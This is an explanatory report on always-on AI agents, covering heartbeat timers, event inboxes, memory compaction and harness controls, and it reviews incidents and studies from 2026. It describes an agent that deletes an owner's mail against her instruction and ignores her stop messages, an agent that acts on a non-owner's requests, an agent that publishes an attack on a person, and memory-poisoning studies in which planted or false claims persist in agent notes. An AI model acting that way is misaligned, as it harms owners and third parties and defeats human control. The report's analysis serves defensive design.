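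She had asked for suggestions, so an agent that forgot only her instruction to wait would still have had no reason to delete anything. The summary must also have changed the task, perhaps from suggesting deletions to cleaning up the inbox. The keep list in the agent's command supports this, since it suggests that the compaction preserved the agent's sorting of the mail but not her condition for acting on it. OpenClaw's reminder to save important information before compaction helps only if the model recognizes a restriction as important.

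An instruction in another file, such as the "Be Proactive!" section of OpenClaw's template, may also have encouraged the agent to act. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had deleted every such instruction she could find beforehand but may have missed one. If so, compaction removed her restriction from the session, while the agent kept receiving the opposite instruction from the file on every turn.

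Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were only minutes old. The harness may have held them back until the run ended, or the model may have received them and continued. The screenshot doesn't show which happened. Fixing the first problem would require a stop command that takes effect at once, while fixing the second would require a control the model can't override.

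Yue started this run herself, and as far as her account shows, no heartbeat was involved. But she had asked for the opposite of what the agent did, so the choice to delete came from the agent, or at least from the model and the compaction together. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an agent choosing a harmful action.

### Causes and missing controls

| | What started it | Who chose the harmful action | What was missing |
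|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's background programs | A non-owner's request | Ash | A condition for stopping |
| Ash's mail reset | A non-owner's request | Ash suggested it and the non-owner approved it | The owner's approval |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Unknown | The agent or its operator | Review before and after publication |
| Yue's deleted mail | The owner's request | The agent | A restriction stored outside the session |

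A control that works in one of these cases may be useless in another. Yue's agent intended to stop once all the old mail was gone, but that stopping rule would have ended the run only after the damage was complete. An expiry date on Ash's programs would have ended the background processes but not prevented the mail reset, which took a single action. Storing the owner's restrictions in a fixed file would have helped Yue, but it can't help when the owner has set no restrictions or wants the harm.

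An approval step would cover the most cases, but it can fail. Ash asked the wrong person, and Yue's agent lost the instruction to ask. Both failures would be less likely if the harness itself blocked deletions until the owner approved them through a channel that nobody else could use.

None of the cases clearly shows an agent waking on a heartbeat, finding nothing to do and harming someone. The attack on Shambaugh comes closest, if the agent learned of the rejection during a scheduled check and chose to write about him. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to send the kindness emails, but Sage had asked it for as many acts of kindness as possible. The evidence that the timer itself is dangerous, because it gives an agent many runs with nothing to do in which it could make a mistake, is therefore more arithmetic than documented incidents.

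### How often such harm occurs

Incidents show that something can happen, but not how often it does. Shapira and colleagues say the same of their own method, in which a single counterexample is enough to demonstrate a weakness. Dividing the failures they found by the number of sessions wouldn't give a failure rate, because the researchers were trying to cause failures. The AI Incident Database collects reports of things that went wrong but doesn't count successful runs.

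Three well-known cases in a month are compatible with very different rates of serious harm. Suppose 200,000 agents, about the number of verified agents that Wilson and colleagues report for Moltbook, each woke every half hour. Together they would make 9.6 million runs a day. If one run in a million did serious harm, February alone would have had nearly 270 such cases, and the public would have heard of only a few.

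Whether a case becomes public also depends on who is affected. Yue works on AI safety at a large company, and Shambaugh wrote about his experience at length. Someone who lost 200 emails at home would probably not have made the news. Stories about rogue agents also spread more easily than stories about owners who gave careless instructions, so the public cases may exaggerate how much the agents decided for themselves.

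The closest counts from 2026 to a measure of harm to other people come from two controlled tests, *SentinelBench* and Kozachek and Srivastava's folders of records, but neither measured that harm directly. Researchers would need complete logs from ordinary owners' agents, including uneventful runs, and a record of what started each run and who chose each action.

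## How background reading changes an agent's memory

The harm in the February cases came from actions that somebody noticed. A polling agent can also change while it appears to do nothing, because each check brings text from strangers into its session that its owner never asked for. If the agent saves some of that text, it may later treat a stranger's claim as its own knowledge. Much of the research on this concerns Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026.

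### Instructions that a website can change

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and people may only watch. To sign an agent up, its owner sent it a link to a file of instructions. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) reproduces the instructions that made agents return. An agent following them added an entry to its HEARTBEAT.md checklist. After that, whenever at least four hours had passed since its last visit, it would fetch a second file from Moltbook's website, follow whatever instructions it contained and record the time.

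The second file stayed on Moltbook's server. Whoever controlled the server could therefore give every visiting agent new orders within hours, without its owner's approval. Willison hoped that the site's owner would never turn on its users and that nobody would hack it. ClawHub, a registry where people share such instruction files, gives a similar warning about the Moltbook file. ClawHub's *Molt Skills*, a third-party copy, shortens the interval to 30 minutes. Reading the instructions before installing them gives an owner little protection, because the second file can change the next day.

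Moltbook's security was poor. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found its database completely unprotected, and that journalists found a way for people to post as any agent. The site went offline for about 44 hours. The open database was a bad sign because thousands of agents took instructions from the site, though it doesn't prove that anyone could have changed the instruction file.

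### Who was writing the posts

The wider public was more interested in what the agents wrote, including manifestos against humanity and a religion based on crustaceans. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), a preliminary draft, analyzed Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote about 129,000 posts and comments. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of these messages, and 93.5% of comments received no reply. Seven texts, some of them advertisements for a cryptocurrency, accounted for 16.1% of all messages. The duplicates are therefore better evidence of spam than of how a typical agent behaves. Among messages that appeared only once, Holtz found few close paraphrases.

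Li tried to separate the agents that acted alone from those that people were prompting. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average:

$$\text{CoV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}.$$

The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.18 for intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and 1.3 for intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

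The first figure is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours on its own and posts in a share $p$ of its runs, chosen at random. Its score is $\sqrt{1-p}$, so it counts as autonomous only if it posts in more than three quarters of its runs. An agent that posts in half of them scores 0.71 and is classed as undecided. An agent that writes three posts in one run and nothing for the next day scores about 1.4 and counts as human-influenced, although nobody prompted it.

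Li tested the method mainly by using the shutdown. Agents could return only after a person had reconnected them, and 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports a link between irregular timing and attentive owners, but an owner who reconnects an agent quickly hasn't necessarily written its posts. Li also searched the posts for signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, and found no relationship between those signs and timing.

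Li traced six of Moltbook's most famous phenomena to their first posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments in the two weeks Li studied. An agent browsing the site was therefore largely reading what a few people wanted it to read. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) also cites Manik's finding that 18.4% of posts contained language meant to get the reader to do something.

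### How settings changed what agents wrote

An agent that posts without prompting still reflects its owner's choices. In a May 2026 study, Wilson and colleagues varied the persona, model and operating rules of their thirteen Moltbook agents. They found large differences in length between personas, and also differences in tone. The agent with a contrarian persona used phrases of disagreement, such as "I disagree" or "however", about 33 times per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the agent with default settings.

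Changing the model had a smaller effect. Average length ranged from 92 words with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 216 with Claude Opus 4.7. The agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stayed in one community, while the default agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote in eight. Wilson and colleagues also say the operating rules, which covered guardrails and memory, had a more moderate effect than persona. Each setting had only one agent, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

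The study measured what the agents wrote, not what they retained. But each agent kept a single session across its runs, so the posts it read stayed in the transcript until compaction. Under OpenClaw's original heartbeat design, those posts would have stayed in the owner's conversation with the agent.

### From exposure to memory to behavior

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, tested what happens after an agent reads false claims in the background. They divide the process into three stages. In *exposure*, the agent reads a false claim during a heartbeat. In *memory*, the claim stays in the session or the agent copies it into a permanent file such as MEMORY.md. In *behavior*, the owner asks about something related and the agent acts on the claim. The claim contains no instructions to the agent, so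 a filter that looks for hidden commands won't detect it.

Suppose Maria's agent reads a newsletter at 09:00 that says the going rate for legal translation has fallen to eight cents a word. The newsletter needs no reply, so the agent doesn't mention it to Maria. That evening she asks the agent to save anything useful from the day, and it writes "Legal translation: 8 cents a word." Three weeks later, in a new session, she asks it to draft a quote for a law firm. It uses the eight-cent rate, and neither of them has reason to connect the rate to the newsletter.

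To avoid exposing other people's agents to false posts, Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, called MissClaw, from the site's own open-source code. Each trial had a fresh community, and the researchers reset the site between trials. They gave five OpenClaw agents different personas but the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The nine scenarios covered three kinds of decision:

- Software security: which version of a program to install, when the posts recommended one with a known flaw.
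- Finance: which of two invented investment services to use, when the posts favored the one with a hidden weakness.
- Academic references: which papers to cite on a topic, when the posts praised a paper that did not exist.

Another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer followed the false claim, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

### Agreement mattered more than authority

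In the first experiment, the owner asked the question immediately after the heartbeat, in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator or an ordinary member had written the post, and whether every comment agreed with it or at least one expressed doubt. The post misled agents most often when a moderator had written it and every comment agreed. The effect remained substantial when an ordinary member had written the post, but it fell sharply when at least one comment expressed doubt, even if a moderator had written the post.

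This is a problem on a site like Moltbook, where posting agreement takes almost no effort. According to Li, about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed, an average of 88 each. Ten approving comments might come from ten independent agents or from one person, and an agent reading the page can't tell which.

The study's figure of 61% comes from this experiment. When both social signals were present, the most easily misled agent, whose persona was bold and fond of risk, followed the false claim in 61% of its answers. The average across all five personas was 47%. The skeptical agent, whose persona included asking for sources, was misled in 17% of its answers. Persona therefore affects what an agent believes as well as how it writes, so an owner who chooses an agreeable assistant may also get one that is easier to mislead.

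Giving the agents a web search tool barely helped, reducing the average from 47% to 44%. Sometimes they chose not to use it, or searched and still trusted the post. In the finance scenarios, a search couldn't have settled the question because the services were fictional.

### What reached later sessions

The second experiment tested whether a false claim could outlast the session. After the heartbeat, the agent did some unrelated tasks, and then the user asked it to save what it had learned. The requests ranged from a casual hint to an explicit instruction to review the day and put useful findings in MEMORY.md. None mentioned the false post. The researchers then started a new session and asked the question. Both social signals were present throughout.

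The third experiment repeated the second in a more realistic setting. The researchers had the agent browse a community instead of sending it to the false post. Those harmless posts made up 19 of the initial 20, and more kept arriving. The table shows the results of both experiments without web search, as shares of all trials.

| Request to save | Saved, one post | Misled later, one post | Saved, among 20 posts | Misled later, among 20 posts |
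|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Explicit mention of MEMORY.md | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The study's other two headline figures, 91% and 76%, are in the last row and describe the conditions most favorable to the false claim. The percentages are consistent with 45 trials per row in each experiment, so 91% and 76% would be 41 and 34 trials. With 45 trials, the drop from 18% to 13% in the fourth column is a difference of two trials and is probably due to chance.

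In the first row, the baseline, the agent had saved nothing and was never misled in the new session, so the errors in the other rows came from its notes. The zeros may not hold for every owner who never asks an agent to save anything, because OpenClaw also prompts its agents to save information without a request from the owner. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of those prompts.

Mixing the false post with ordinary ones cut saving by about two thirds and later errors by about three quarters in the last row. But a polling agent comes back. Suppose that it browses such a community once a day, that each day brings a new false post and that its owner gives a casual hint to save every evening. At a 9% risk per day, the chance that it saves at least one false claim in 30 days is

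$$1-(1-0.09)^{30}\approx0.94.$$

Nobody knows how common false posts are in what ordinary agents read, and the days may not be independent. The calculation shows only that a low rate per visit can add up over a month. A saved claim has no effect until the owner asks about the same subject, so most saved claims would probably never matter.

### Why a note is worse than a bad search result

An agent can also find a false claim when its owner asks it to search the web, but then the owner knows that a search took place and can usually open a link to the source. A mistake affects only that answer. When the agent reads the claim during a heartbeat, the owner doesn't know that it read anything. If the agent's note leaves out the source, the agent can't check it later either, and it gives the claim the same weight as a fact the owner supplied. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering". Psychologists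 describe a similar failure in people, who may remember a claim but forget that it came from somebody unreliable.

The results offer some support for this explanation. With both social signals present and no web search, the agents followed the false claim in 47% of answers immediately after reading it. In a new session, after the most explicit request to save, they followed it in 76%, although a forum post's influence would be expected to fade. A note reading "version 3.2.1 is ready for production" may be more persuasive than the original post because it omits the forum, its moderator and the commenters. However, the request to save "useful findings" may also have led the agent to endorse the claim when it wrote the note. Zhang and colleagues didn't test notes with and without their sources, which would settle the question.

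Web search helped more in the new session than in the old one, reducing the 76% to 42%. The largest drop was in finance, from 73% to 20%, even though the services didn't exist. Perhaps an agent with only a short note treated finding no trace of the service as a warning sign, while an agent with a page full of approving comments in its session did not.

An agent can leave a date out of its notes, just as it can leave out a source. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gives the example of a document with payment instructions that apply only until 30 June. If the agent saves the account number without the date, the note is accurate when written, but in July the agent may use it to send a payment to the wrong account. As with inherited goal drift, a later run acts on an earlier run's text without knowing the circumstances that explained it.

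A better note for Maria's agent would be "A newsletter of 3 March claims that legal translation now costs 8 cents a word. Not checked." This note is longer, and the agent might still use the figure, but it could tell Maria where the figure came from if she asked.

### The February fix and later tests

Zhang and colleagues used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. In February, OpenClaw added *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns*, which makes the harness record the transcript's length before each heartbeat. If the run ends with HEARTBEAT_OK, an empty reply or a duplicate of an earlier alert, the harness cuts the transcript back to that length. The stated purpose was to save space in the context window by removing exchanges with "zero information".

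The change also removes whatever the agent read in those runs, so the agent would no longer include it if later asked to save the day's findings. In the example, Maria's agent would have lost the newsletter at 09:00. But if the same run had also found the client's message about the 11:00 meeting, the agent would have sent an alert, and everything it had read, including the newsletter, would have stayed in the session. Cutting the transcript also doesn't undo a note that the agent wrote to a file during the run. Running heartbeats in a separate session keeps what the agent reads out of the main session even when it sends an alert, but notes it writes to files still remain.

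No one appears to have published an exact replication on a later version of OpenClaw by early October 2026, so nobody has measured how much the fix helps. The original results come from a simulated network, one small model and false posts that never adapted to the agent. Later studies used newer models, but they tested content designed to get into an agent's memory rather than ordinary misinformation.

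These studies suggest that stronger models are harder to fool but not immune. In email tests by the same group (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never saved false memories from simple planted instructions, but messages optimized to plant them succeeded in most background runs. Chen and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes with several memory systems and three models, including GPT-5.5. The planted content persisted in 84% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50%. These rates are high partly because the test starts with the agent already exposed to the content and working on a task that involves writing to memory.

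*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an agent saves something harmful. In tests on nanobot, models wrote planted tasks into their heartbeat file in anywhere from 3% of attempts, with GPT-5.4, to 93%, with an open Qwen3 model. Once the tasks were there, all five models usually carried them out, and the effect did not fade over five later sessions. This is unsurprising, since each session started fresh with the same file, but it means an owner can't expect a harmful note to lose its effect over time.

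Labeling the whole memory as untrusted reduced what some models saved but rarely changed how they used existing entries. The label covers both the owner's true preferences and the stranger's claim, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart. The researchers also told agents that they could inspect their memory and remove suspicious entries, but the agents removed none over the five later sessions.

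Asking an agent to clean up its memory works better, but not reliably. When Chen and colleagues had agents repair a memory that contained planted content, the agents removed or neutralized it and kept everything they needed in 56% of cases. In the rest, they left the planted content in place or lost a good entry along with it.

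## How the designs changed during 2026: events, timers, memory and stopping rules

Agents don't reliably clean up their own memory, and a model's decision to stop lasts only until the next trigger. During 2026, developers moved more of the control over memory and stopping into the harness, the ordinary code that runs the model. This code now stores incoming events, limits how long an agent can sleep, ends forgotten loops and controls how much of a conversation the model reads at each check. Developers based most of these changes on engineering judgment, though one test from autumn 2026 compared several ways of waking an agent.

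Anthropic's guide for developers divides an always-on agent into five parts. An event inbox and timers control when the agent wakes, memory carries information from one run to the next, permissions limit what the agent can do, and an outbox delivers its work to the owner.

Anthropic attributes the return of such agents to models with better judgment and to lower prices. Switching from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78% on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and the cost of typical work by 40%. If the cost of a check fell by 78%, the best polling interval under the square-root formula would be roughly half as long. Owners would then have good reason to wake their agents about twice as often, which would also double the opportunities for needless action.

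### An inbox for events

An inbox addresses the competing runs and lost events that can result when event sources call the agent directly. Every source sends its events to the inbox instead. The simplest version in Anthropic's guide has three parts:

- a durable list, usually a database table, which survives a crash;
- a handler, usually a web address, which writes each event to the list;
- a worker, a background program that reads the list and starts the runs.

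The inbox also records the status of each event and removes duplicates.

Suppose two clients write to Maria within two seconds, both asking for a meeting on Thursday at 11:00. Her agent may reserve times in her calendar, and it keeps one note of open requests. Without an inbox:

- 09:00:00. The mail server calls the agent about client A, and run 1 starts.
- 09:00:02. The mail server calls it about client B, and run 2 starts.
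- 09:00:08. Both runs have read the calendar and found 11:00 free.
- 09:00:14. Both have reserved 11:00. Run 2 saves its note last and overwrites the one from run 1.

Maria now has a double booking and a note that mentions only client B. Each run acted sensibly on the information it had. With an inbox:

- 09:00:00. The handler writes event A to the list as "waiting".
- 09:00:01. The worker marks it "running" and starts a run.
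- 09:00:02. The handler writes event B to the list as "waiting".
- 09:00:05. The mail server sends event A again because it never received a confirmation. The handler recognizes the event's identifier and ignores the copy.
- 09:00:20. The run ends with 11:00 reserved for client A. The worker marks event A "done" and starts a run for event B.
- 09:00:40. The second run finds 11:00 taken and suggests 11:30 to Maria.

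Such collisions needn't be rare. If events arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and a run lasts $r$ hours, the chance that another event arrives during a run is

$$1-e^{-\lambda r}.$$

With ten events an hour and runs of 22 seconds, about 6% of events arrive while another run is in progress, or nearly five collisions in an eight-hour day. Mail often comes in bursts, which would raise the number. Most collisions do no harm because the events are unrelated.

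The design works only if the worker handles one event at a time for each agent. Two workers reading the same list would bring back the double booking. The drawback is that client B's request has to wait for client A's run to finish.

A crash is harder to handle. Suppose the machine fails after the second run has messaged Maria but before the worker marks event B "done". After the restart, the list still shows event B as "running". If the worker starts it again, Maria gets the message twice, but if the worker never restarts such events, a run that crashed before doing anything would never finish its work. Repeating a payment does harm, unlike repeating a search, so a careful design also gives each outgoing action an identifier and refuses to carry out the same one twice. Removing duplicates works only on copies of the same event. If client A sends both an email and a calendar invitation, the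 inbox treats them as two events, and the model has to recognize that they belong together.

Cloudflare's *Autonomous responses* describes a commercial version. The program stores an event, immediately returns a receipt and lets the sender check the event's status later. The event's text joins the conversation only when its run begins, so a waiting event can't interfere with the model's current work. Cloudflare also tells developers to wait until the conversation is stable before starting a run from a timer or webhook. A conversation is stable when the model isn't writing, no approval is outstanding and no further turn is queued. If someone leaves an approval unanswered all weekend, the wait times out, and the developer has to decide what happens to the events still waiting.

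### Four ways to set the next wake-up

**A fixed interval** needs no judgment from the model. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* lists four kinds of timer: a delay, a date, a cron schedule and a repeating interval. Simple rules can make a fixed timer less annoying, as in two of the companion programs that *A Life of Its Own* examines. Activity resets pulse's heartbeat timer, so it doesn't fire right after the owner has been chatting. Leon waits longer before its next suggestion when the owner turns one down, and it holds notifications during quiet hours.

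**An agent that chooses when to wake** can wait briefly before a deadline and longer at night, but it may forget to set the next wake time. In *Building Autonomous Agent Infrastructure* (2026), a developer describes an agent that planned its next task but failed, for the third time in a week, to create the calendar entry that would start it. Ding and colleagues used TriggerBench to test whether agents act on a stored condition without a reminder, and found that they did so much less reliably as their context grew.

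**A learned schedule** uses past results to decide what the agent does when it wakes. Su (2026), in *Simulating Human Cognition*, proposes a heartbeat that ticks at regular times $t_k=k\,\Delta t$. At each tick, a scheduler chooses an activity

$$a_k=\pi(\mathbf{s}_k;\Theta),$$

where $\mathbf{s}_k$ describes the agent's internal state and surroundings, and $\Theta$ stands for the settings it has learned from its logs. The activities include carrying out a task, recalling an experience, analyzing a failure and "dreaming", in which the agent reorganizes its memory, simulates alternatives to past events and may set itself new goals. Su lets the interval vary, but the scheduler mainly learns what to think about at each tick, which is a different problem from learning when to wake. The scheduler also takes recent actions into account, so that it can avoid choosing the same failed one forever.

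Su reports that the scheduler learned effectively from past data, but three parts of the design look risky for an agent with access to a real mailbox. First, a quiet tick leads to dreaming, which Su describes as intensive processing, so the agent uses a lot of computation even when it has nothing to do. Second, the agent grades its own activities, and the AI Village's count of kind acts showed how easily an agent's own score can replace the owner's goal. Third, when no known activity seems good enough, the scheduler picks one at random with probability $\epsilon$, which is reasonable for exploring a simulation but a poor way to handle clients. If $\epsilon=0.1$ and no known activity seems good enough at ten ticks a day, the agent makes one random choice a day on average.

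**Pushed events** wake the agent when something happens, and much of the work in 2026 went into deciding which changes should wake it. In *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026), the agent stores the user's condition, and a filter wakes it only when new information meets that condition. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer, which often wait a fixed time for a page to load. A small watcher estimates the probability of events such as an error message or a new dialog box, and fixed thresholds determine whether to interrupt or wake the agent. Every step also has a maximum waiting time in case the watcher misses the change.

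The same safety net would work for a mailbox. In the earlier example, with four events a day and checks at $0.05, polling at the best interval cost $0.98 a day. A trigger for each event plus one daily check of the whole mailbox would cost $0.25. Hunt and colleagues' model failed to match finished jobs to waiting agents 3.6% of the time. If the trigger missed events at the same rate, each missed event would wait 12 hours on average for the daily check. At $0.10 per event for each hour of delay, that would add about $0.17 a day, for a total of $0.42.

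### Timers tested over simulated weeks

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how the choice of timer affects agents over several weeks. It replays news, market prices and Reddit posts from after 1 March 2026 on a simulated clock that moves forward only when the agent waits. The eight tasks include sending a daily digest, warning of news before a prediction market reacts to it, and finding posts that will become popular. Each agent has a fixed budget.

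The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent chose how long to sleep each time. In the second, it wrote a watcher, a program that checked for changes and decided when to call the model. In the third, it managed a list of scheduled jobs, each set to run once or repeatedly. The table shows average scores for two models on two tasks. A score is high only if the agent catches most of what it should and raises few false alarms.

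| | Sleep | Watcher | Scheduled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, news alerts | 11.2 | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, news alerts | 13.2 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, popular posts | 43.3 | 38.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, popular posts | 23.9 | 26.3 | 38.7 |

No arrangement was best in every case, and most of these gaps are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. For popular posts, the standard deviations range from 5 to 21 points. GPT-5.6 Luna's results on news alerts are the exception, with standard deviations of about one point, so it probably does perform worse with sleep on that task.

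Scheduled jobs had the clearest advantage in two routine tasks that required a web browser, where agents that chose how long to sleep sometimes skipped whole days. In another task, a Claude Haiku agent delivered its daily digest correctly for a week, slept for three weeks and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. A likely explanation is that a sleeping agent has only one future wake-up, so one bad choice can make it miss weeks of work. A recurring job runs again the next day unless the agent changes or deletes it.

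Agents can wake on time and still fail. One Qwen agent with scheduled jobs woke at every trigger and did nothing each time. Another agent missed the notifications it was supposed to send because it decided to wait for more comments first. In a forecasting task, the agents with scheduled jobs woke most often and did worse than those that slept, because they kept pushing their forecasts toward certainty. An owner would hardly notice that these revisions were needless, since each one looks like diligent work.

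Agents also seldom corrected a poor sleep interval. In the popular-posts task, they generally kept the interval they had chosen at the start, and the weekly median interval changed by less than an hour. One Qwen agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs with a six-hour interval scored 38.

Jin and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't depend on the agent noticing its mistake. They started three copies of the agent and accepted only the actions of whichever had done best so far, dropping the weaker copies early on day 2 and on day 7. In the popular-posts task, this improved the average for both models with every kind of timer, at 1.61 times the cost on average, but it didn't consistently help with news alerts. It also requires an objective score within days, which is available for a shop but not for Maria's mailbox.

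The researchers chose cheaper models because stronger ones would have exhausted the budget, and they ran each setup only three to six times. They caution against ranking individual combinations of model and timer. Their examples of failure are more useful than the averages, because a harness can prevent some of those failures.

### How Claude Code limits a loop

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command called /loop that repeats a prompt while a session stays open. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* gives the example of checking every five minutes whether new software has finished installing. The loop runs at the interval the user sets. If the user doesn't set one, the model chooses a delay of between one minute and one hour after each run finishes and prints its reason.

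The one-hour maximum would have cut the Claude Haiku agent's three-week sleep to an hour, but it wouldn't have helped the Qwen agent that woke on time and did nothing.

When a self-paced task is complete, the model makes a stop call, which cancels the next wake-up. This lets the harness distinguish a finished task from one where the model forgot to schedule its next run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, if a run ends with neither a new wake-up nor a stop call, the harness wakes the agent once more about 20 minutes later. If that run doesn't set a wake-up either, the loop ends.

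Suppose the model forgets with probability $q$ in each run. Without the fallback, the loop lasts $1/q$ runs on average. With it, the loop ends only after two lapses in a row, which takes an average of

$$\frac{1+q}{q^2}$$

runs. For $q=0.05$, this raises the average from 20 runs to 420. At one run every half hour, that is the difference between ten hours and almost nine days. The formula assumes that one lapse doesn't make the next more likely. The runs share a session, so the model may imitate its own mistake, and the real gain is probably smaller. The fallback also costs one unnecessary run whenever the model finishes its task but forgets the stop call.

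Every recurring task expires after seven days, when it runs one last time and deletes itself. This limits how long a forgotten loop can run, but a frequent one can still be expensive. At $0.05 a run, a task that runs every minute would cost roughly $500 for about 10,000 runs, while an hourly task would cost $8.40 for 168 runs. A budget would limit spending more directly. The expiry also ends loops that the user still wants, so Anthropic recommends other kinds of scheduled task for longer-term work.

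The harness doesn't make up for missed runs. If several come due while the model is busy, the task fires once when the model is free. After the user closes and resumes a session, a recurring task continues with its next scheduled run, but a self-paced loop doesn't restart. This avoids a burst of identical checks, but it can leave gaps. If Maria's agent looks only at "mail from the last hour" and her laptop is closed from noon to three, it misses mail that arrived in between. Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox* words this better, asking for all messages "since the previous run".

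A recurring task can also start late, because Anthropic spreads the runs out so that thousands of sessions don't call its servers at the same moment. The delay is at most half the gap between runs and never more than 30 minutes. An hourly check set for 09:00 could start at 09:30, too late to warn Maria about a meeting at 09:15.

Sometimes the model can avoid the loop by using a tool that runs a script in the background and passes on each new line of output, much like the watchers in *ReLiveGym*. The user can also connect an outside service that sends its events into the session.

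### OpenClaw turns heartbeats into jobs

OpenClaw's heartbeat originally ran in the owner's conversation with the full set of instruction files. By the spring of 2026, owners could change both with settings described in OpenClaw's documentation. One starts each heartbeat in an isolated session, which greatly reduces its cost. The other, called light context, loads HEARTBEAT.md as the only instruction file.

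Light context removes the "Be Proactive!" section of AGENTS.md, which encourages the agent to find work. An owner could easily miss that it also removes the template's rule to ask before sending email or posting in public, which is in the same file. An owner who turns on light context should therefore copy that rule into the checklist.

OpenClaw already postponed heartbeats while the main conversation or a cron job was busy. A later setting also postpones them while the agent's helper agents are working. This prevents a heartbeat from interrupting a task, but an agent that is always busy would rarely run one. All three settings were off by default.

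OpenClaw also gave the model a tool for reporting the result of a heartbeat. Each call specifies whether to notify the owner and, if so, includes the text to send. The harness no longer relies on a code word in the reply, so a warning that happens to contain HEARTBEAT_OK can reach the owner.

Then OpenClaw stopped using a separate mechanism for the heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a program that converts each heartbeat into an ordinary job, which the owner can edit, disable or delete. The program accepts heartbeat settings from versions released since July 2026, and by October the project's documentation described the heartbeat as a scheduled job, so the change came between those months. OpenClaw's August release included many fixes to the job system, including one for schedules that changed unexpectedly.

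Under OpenClaw's new rule, a check's schedule, prompt, notes, model, session and delivery settings all belong to one job. Before, an owner had to look for them in a settings file, HEARTBEAT.md and a separate list of cron jobs. Keeping them in one place, with a history of runs, makes it easier to find out what an agent does and to stop it. OpenClaw doesn't give an explicit reason for the change, but this is probably the purpose, or a large part of it.

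The harness no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. The program moves its contents into the job's private notes, which the agent can read and change during a run without gaining access to other jobs. Adding a line to HEARTBEAT.md, as Moltbook's instructions said to do, would no longer schedule anything by itself. But the notes are still part of the prompt, so any false claim or planted task in them can influence every later run of that job.

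The conversion also removed the filter for identical alerts that OpenClaw had added in January. OpenClaw warns owners that agents may now deliver repeated updates. Owners who relied on the filter have to prevent them through the job's prompt or notes.

New installations get one job, named "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation. If the owner deletes it, it stays deleted. So the default still uses a shared session, with all its drawbacks.

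### A fresh session or a shared one

In a shared session, the agent can see that Maria phoned a client ten minutes ago. It also rereads old mistakes, strangers' posts and superseded instructions at every check, which adds to the cost. A fresh session avoids these problems, but the agent then knows about the phone call only if it is in its notes.

Settings can also carry over from a heartbeat to the main conversation when they share a session. According to OpenClaw, if an owner runs heartbeats on a small model to save money, the next turn of the main conversation may still use that model, and the conversation may be too long for it. Isolated heartbeats prevent this.

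Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, argue against relying on one long conversation history. Their example at Google is an agent that guides a new employee through two weeks of paperwork, with days of waiting between steps. They report that a model that resumes with the full transcript may confuse the steps or treat an approval as given when it wasn't. They recommend storing the current step explicitly, outside the conversation, and letting an event such as a signed document wake the agent. The tutorial includes no measurements, but its argument fits the finding from the trading simulations that histories can override instructions.

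An explicit record works well when the designer knows the steps in advance, but nobody can list every fact that might matter for Maria's mailbox. OpenClaw offers a compromise: a job that runs separately but receives a limited part of the conversation from when the owner created the job. This context includes the reason for the job but not the phone call that came afterward.

Another approach keeps everything but shows the model only part of it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) separates the session from the context window. *The Agentic Runtime*, a commentary on the system, explains that the harness adds every event to a permanent log and can return to it after compaction. Summer Yue's instruction to wait would have survived in such a log, but it would have protected her mail only if the harness or the model had looked it up before the first deletion. A fixed file that the harness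 loads on every run is therefore still safer for restrictions.

Since May 2026, Anthropic has also offered "dreaming" as a research preview. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and revises the memories. Dreaming could remove outdated notes, but it could also turn a false claim that appears in several sessions into a general lesson, which would be harder to trace than the original note.

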